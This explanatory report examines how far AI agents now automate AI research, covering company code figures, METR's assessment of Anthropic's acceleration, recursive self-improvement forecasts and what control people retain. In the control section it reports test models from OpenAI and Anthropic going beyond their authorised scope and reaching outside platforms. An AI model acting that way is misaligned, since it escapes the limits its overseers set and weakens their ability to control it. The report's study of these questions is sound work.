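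Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The comparison favours the agents, since two people working normal hours would have spent only about 80 hours on the problem, but the extra time alone can hardly explain such a large difference in results.

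People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. One possible reason is that the agents had hundreds of hours to try things against one fixed score, and found methods that suited that particular set-up. A supervision method that works only in a small experiment would be of little use for the systems it is meant for.

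The results look worse when experts judge the research as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and researchers may be hard to please on their own questions. But the questions came with no score for the agents to improve, so the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

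## Records from companies: how much of AI development AI now does

AI companies also use their models for everyday engineering and research, much of which has no score to improve. The companies' internal records cover far more of this work than any experiment does, but each company decides what to count and what to publish. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures on how much of its code AI writes. In November 2026, it also let an outside group publish an assessment of how fast its models are improving.

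### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines the company merged into its production code in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking software misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code that ordinary tools generated automatically. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

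The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Claude's code has therefore mostly added to the old output rather than replacing it. People don't necessarily type more than they used to, since the rest includes automatically generated code and lines by Claude that the software missed. One employee reported writing no code for about five months.

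Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Activity has also surged outside the AI companies. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. That weekly rate equals about 14 billion a year, or 14 times the 2025 total, but few people would claim that programmers' usefulness has grown by the same factor.

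The extra lines are probably worth something, though. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree, and he assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. A textbook model of production shows how much depends on such assumptions:

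output = codeᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on code. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output is multiplied by 8ᵃ, which is 2.8 if a is 0.5 but only 1.5 if a is 0.2. If Claude also uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles when a is 0.5.

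### Doing the work and directing it

The share of lines Claude writes also doesn't show who decided what to write. Claude could write 80% of the code whether an engineer dictates every function or only names a goal. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers seem to have stayed closely involved. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the 132 engineers Anthropic surveyed could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones.

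Engineers have since given Claude larger jobs. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. On its most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Part of the rise may come from engineers choosing different problems as they learn what Claude can do.

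Anthropic also tested whether Claude could decide what to do next in a research project. It chose 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models received the record up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the 13-point difference is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

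Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly, and almost any sensible colleague might do well on them. It therefore repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. How useful the model's advice would be overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they do so in a share q of their decisions, the model has the better idea in

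0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. For q = 0.1, this is about 24%. It passes 50% only when q is above 68%, and a researcher who chose badly that often would probably need a different job. The formula counts how often the model wins and not by how much, so advice that occasionally prevents an expensive mistake could still be valuable. A researcher who already suspects that a project is off course would have good reason to ask.

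In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role, since Claude still did this work under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings. Still, the index comes closer than a line count to measuring who directs the work, and its 26% is much lower than the 80% for code.

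OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This system is well short of OpenAI's next goal, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as having a model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment research.

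### How much faster people think they work

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express, by October staff were estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These later figures come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

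Programmers have been wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason to distrust polls on the question. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated a speedup of 18% for developers who returned and 4% for new recruits. These estimates probably understate the benefit, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Neither result is much evidence about the models of late 2026.

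In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

People also seem to give lower numbers when a survey asks about value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the extra work is presumably worth less, because people were already doing their most important work before AI sped them up. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic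 gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

Even an accurate figure for one person's speed would not be the speed of the whole company. Suppose an experiment takes one day to set up and three days to run. If AI makes the set-up 12 times as fast, the experiment takes 3.08 days instead of 4, so the whole process is only 1.3 times as fast. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

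overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and with p = 0.25 the overall speedup can never exceed 1.33, however large s becomes. Researchers can get around part of this by running more experiments at once, if they have the computers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

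METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, starts instead from how fast Anthropic's models have improved and then examines how much of that is due to AI.

Anthropic invited METR to do the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. One team member received a job offer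 from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

According to a list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to non-public information that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

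### From benchmark scores to "about twice as fast"

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. As a hypothetical example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points in the year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9, meaning that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

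| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic gave with Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Using only public releases would have shown a smaller change and made it harder to tell a lasting increase in pace from a single jump.

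The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The much wider range in the last row comes largely from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are relative to one another. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so recent models appear to have advanced further if the analyst spaces the hardest tasks more widely. METR found that most of these alternative spacings fit the data about equally well, so the results can't show which one is right.

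METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or developers elsewhere may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first is a serious worry because low early scores can make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

METR also based its final judgement partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR may be overstating the acceleration if it doesn't extend to messier work. The benchmarks used for the estimate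 therefore have the same main weakness as the coding tests.

On this evidence, a faster pace is more likely than not, though the exact factor of two is uncertain. METR's finding may also be more credible because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, partly because it ruled out another cause. Anthropic has kept increasing the computing power it uses to train its models, but that growth did not speed up, so METR concluded that it didn't cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. But according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks such causes can't explain why it has lasted so long.

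The 80% is the weakest headline figure. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the scores began to rise faster, so the faster rise alone is not evidence of AI's contribution. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on AI's share. Ruling out other causes also works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and the result can't be checked against an Anthropic without Claude.

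The people METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers mentioned "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. METR also saw no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

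If METR is right about the cause, Claude models are making Anthropic better at producing Claude models. That would already meet the broader definition of recursive self-improvement, in which the system that improves itself is a whole organisation of people, agents and computers. But a single increase in pace, with people still choosing the direction, is much less than a process that keeps accelerating on its own.

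### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

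McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding aggregate measures that would help outsiders judge the size of the effect. Some of those measures may also reveal how Anthropic got its results, though.

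Anthropic has reasons to report both a higher and a lower number. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose product improves itself. But its safety policy imposes demanding duties if the pace of progress doubles, which is a reason to report a lower number. METR has an interest too, since it notes that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future. It criticised them anyway, and challenged one of Anthropic's risk assessments on the same day, which is some evidence that it was not simply protecting its access.

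### Faster than before, or faster than without AI

It challenged the assessment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) reports that, according to the company, AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This and METR's finding of about twice the earlier pace can both be true, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while the August report compared it with the pace Anthropic would have without AI.

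Both statements can be true at once. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the company would now be moving at 1.2 without AI, so AI makes it 1.67 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The table shows the same calculation for other shares of the increase.

| Share of the increase due to AI | Pace without that share | Pace with AI ÷ pace without |
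|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.00 |

On these figures, AI would have doubled the pace only if it had caused the entire increase. But Anthropic's staff already used some AI before October 2025, so the old pace of 1 was partly due to AI. If AI had supplied a tenth of it, today's pace without any AI would be 1.1, and the ratio would rise from 1.67 to 1.82. The factor of two and the 80% are both too uncertain to show whether the ratio is above or below 2.

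Anthropic's private figures were also close to the threshold. According to Brinsa, the version of the August report that METR read had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

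No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

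On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety document assesses a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

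## Surveys and forecasts of AI systems building their successors

Anthropic's statement to investors was partly a forecast, and the reasoning behind such forecasts goes back to 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during World War II, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

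### The premises behind "unquestionably"

Good's conclusion depends on several premises. People must be able to build the first machine, and somebody must put it to work on designing the next. Design must depend mainly on thinking, so that slow experiments or a shortage of chips don't hold it up. Each improvement must also help enough with the next to make up for the easiest improvements being made first. Good's argument doesn't justify this last premise. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his sentence and reply that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

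Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions the related assumption that capable systems with goals would naturally try to improve themselves. The argument matters more for a system acting on its own than for AI companies today, where staff assign models the work of improving AI systems whether or not the models would choose it.

### A loop above one and a loop below one

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company, and they take 12 months to double their software's efficiency for the first time. The same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much work as the one before, the larger workforce finishes the second in 12 × 1.6 / 2 = 9.6 months, and each doubling goes 1.25 times as fast as the previous one. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second lasts 15 months, and each doubling goes 0.8 times as fast as the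 previous one.

| Doubling | Each needs 1.6 times the work of the last | 2 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 12 months | 18.8 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 12 months | 23.4 months |
| First ten together | 4.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |

AI systems improve their own software in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the 1.6 column. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, where capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. No physical system can do that, so a real loop would have to weaken eventually, and what matters in practice is how much capabilities improve before it does.

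### How strong the loop is now

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so doubling their efficiency doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a METR researcher, estimated how far short it falls. They looked for the point at which progress would accelerate even if the company added no more people or computers, and multiplied three quantities:

loop strength = (efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

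All three are measured in proportional terms, and a result above 1 means acceleration. They put the first at 1 because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to reach 1, that gain would have to double the company's research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

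The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Even if a later model made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported, the productivity gain is only about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 1.5, giving the loop a strength of 0.56.

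The result is sensitive to the inputs, though. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, and other surveys put the productivity gain nearer to twofold. Putting these into the same formula gives:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

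Three of the four combinations fall below 1. The remaining one is the least likely, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff productivity also overstates the gain in research, which needs computers as well as staff. They expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate how strong the loop is today. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure.

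### What could hold it back

The loop would weaken if something other than AI ability became the limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider several candidates:

- **Human judgement.** Agents may be able to do most of the research but lack the taste to choose good problems, so people's time limits the rest.
- **Experiments.** In 2024, by one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on work other than final training runs. A clever agent still has to wait its turn for the machines.
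- **Other computing power.** Running more AI researchers takes chips, and so does training each successor.
- **Data.** Some progress has come from better training data, which may be harder to get than better code.

A self-improvement loop could also make rapid progress for a while and then stall. By Amdahl's law, agents that can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training can't cut the total cost by more than half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Many observers say agents have so far made the easiest improvements.

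Revenue could have the opposite effect, since better models earn money that pays for more chips and data. But power stations and data centres take years to build, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case for taking an explosion seriously

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express more worry in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, rather than infinite progress.

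They ask what would happen after full automation. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands of people these companies employ. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency can double each time research effort doubles. In the table of doubling times, r is about 1.5 in the accelerating column, 1 in the steady one and 0.76 in the fading one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in this range and nothing else ran short, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

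That condition is hard to meet. Training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They write that the limited data suggest software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. The estimates of r also come from years when people did the research. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1, progress would continue at a steady pace after full automation.

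Chan and colleagues cite the economists' work and agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are getting close. On timing, they say only that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Forecasts with dates

Others have given more definite dates, but for different events. akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes a May 2026 essay in which Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He defined this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company with such a system could still employ people, and successors would not necessarily arrive any faster than they do now.

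OpenAI has set March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher, but has not given a probability of meeting it. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the company also said that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on whether people can keep control.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Both definitions compare AI with people working without it, so a company could reach either milestone while its staff still contributed to the work.

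The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later, then earlier. By April 2025, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had shifted his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

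These forecasts had relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

The biggest recent change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They were responding to METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. From this they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level their scenario reached five months later. But the 1.7 figure relies on METR's very uncertain guess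 that AI caused 80% of the speedup.

Not everyone who found the METR report important changed their forecast as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Few surveys ask a wider group about this. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report that both groups thought the acceleration plausible but unlikely.

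| Date | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts in METR's survey | Effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| August 2025 | Superforecasters in METR's survey | The same | 8% (median) |
| May 2026 | Clark | A system that could plausibly build its successor without people, by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | 50% |
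| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| November 2026 | thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

The survey's low estimates are consistent with Clark's high one, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the speed of progress. The survey is also over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

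A median forecast date for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, can't stand in for a forecast of when AI systems might build their successors. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many quick tests, so AI might automate it well before it could do the work of a biologist, who has to wait for physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one. Conversely, an AI as capable as people in every field might still progress slowly if chips were scarce.

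### The doubters

Naam thinks benchmarks have misled the forecasters. He writes that between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If so, each point gained on a capability index adds less to real research than it seems to, and the feedback loop is weaker. Lifland and colleagues measured progress against the same scenario and found it ahead of schedule. But they relied on Anthropic, while Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published enough detail. Both could be right about the companies they studied, and similar data from Anthropic would help settle this.

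HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the Chan paper. He has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, largely because they learn from text and have no proper model of the physical world. This is a good reason to doubt that language models building their successors would end in the machine Good imagined, but a weaker reason to doubt that the process could start, since improving training code takes much less than human-level intelligence in every field.

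Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Someone or something has to supply the signal that shows whether a system has improved, and change it when it stops being useful. In practice people do much of this, in companies that also supply the chips, electricity and money. Salvaggio points out that the agents in a swarm are usually copies of one trained model, so they may keep converging on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and cites agents that kept pursuing failed approaches when researchers gave them questions from unpublished papers.

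The question is worth asking anyone who claims that AI is improving itself, because the answer determines who could stop the process. The answer doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. The economists' condition holds the number of people fixed but doesn't remove them, so a loop that includes a thousand researchers could still have a strength above 1. The microphone is also an awkward example for a sceptic, because it howls only when the loop amplifies sound. The howl is useless because the loop amplifies mostly one pitch, and AI research could go wrong in a similar way if scores on checkable tasks rise quickly while everything else improves slowly.

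### How much weight opinion can bear

Surveys and forecasts show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but they can't show that any of these people are right, since nobody has a record of predicting an event of this kind. Several forecasters changing their minds together may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who warn of these risks as a small world, and many of them were reacting to the same METR report, whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted.

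Many of the best-informed people also have money at stake. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which was about to sell shares when the November forecasts came out and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up the company's AI work further over the next 12 months. Investors are likely to welcome such a claim, and the company making it has little to lose if the acceleration comes a few years late.

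People inside the companies have seen data that outsiders haven't, and their commercial interest doesn't make their forecasts false. That interest also doesn't explain why university researchers such as Hinton and Bengio signed the same paper, or why the paper recommends that governments require more reporting from the companies and prepare limits on automated research. Outside forecasters have reputations to protect as well. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario set in 2027, but in December 2025 it published much later dates, which counts in its favour.

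## What people still control when AI writes the code

AI companies are already deciding which parts of building new AI systems to hand over to existing ones. Suppose an engineer wants a training program to run faster and gives the job to an AI agent. Someone has to choose speed as the objective, write the new code, judge whether it works and merge it into the shared codebase. Someone also has to give the agent access to files and machines, and be able to start or stop those machines. A company can hand over one of these powers and keep the rest.

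### Which powers have moved

| Power | What AI systems now do at leading companies | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Most of it | Describe what they want and write a small remainder |
| Choosing the objective | Suggest ideas and next steps | Set priorities and supply most of the main ideas |
| Judging results | Run tests, review code, grade other agents' work | Decide what counts as good and check part of the work |
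| Admitting changes | Review changes before they merge | Set the rules for merging and approve many changes |
| Granting access | Pass work on to other agents | Decide which networks, data and machines agents can reach |
| Running or stopping the hardware | Launch and monitor some training runs | Buy and allocate machines, pause or cancel runs |

Writing code is the part of programming that has shifted most to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

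AI agents also do some of the daily work of running the machines. In *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the software that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these figures don't show how agents would do on all of the company's work.

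People have kept more of the power to choose objectives. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports how OpenAI's researchers assigned credit for the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of initial training credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People may well give themselves too much credit in such interviews, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long.

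### Three views of who is in control

Some people think nothing essential has changed, because humans start the process and can stop it. An agent runs on machines that a company pays for, and the company can cut its power or cancel its passwords without understanding the program. In 2026, after test models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their authorised scope and reached outside platforms, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only once it had cut off their internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation.

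These cases show that a company can stop its own systems, but it did so after the incidents. A company that doesn't notice a problem has no reason to stop anything, which was Wiener's point about the driver who brakes too late. Stopping agents also becomes harder as people come to depend on them. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

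People may not always start the process themselves, either. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. He puts Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4, where Claude would start most of the agents and people would "steer by intent and monitor by exception". A person would still have started the first agent, but that would be weak evidence of who controls the agents running later.

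A more moderate view is that control has moved from writing code to specifying and checking it, as it did once before. Programmers used to write the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and now they leave that to a compiler, a program that translates source code into those instructions. Hardly anyone reads the compiler's output, yet few people would say that programmers have lost control of their programs. On this view, an engineer who tells an agent what to build and tests the result has the same kind of control at a higher level.

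Some experimental evidence suggests that specifying still matters. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents over ten rounds. A good benchmark had to be valid and hard, so a low score for the agents that took it was a good sign. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the benchmarks, then took the best version of each.

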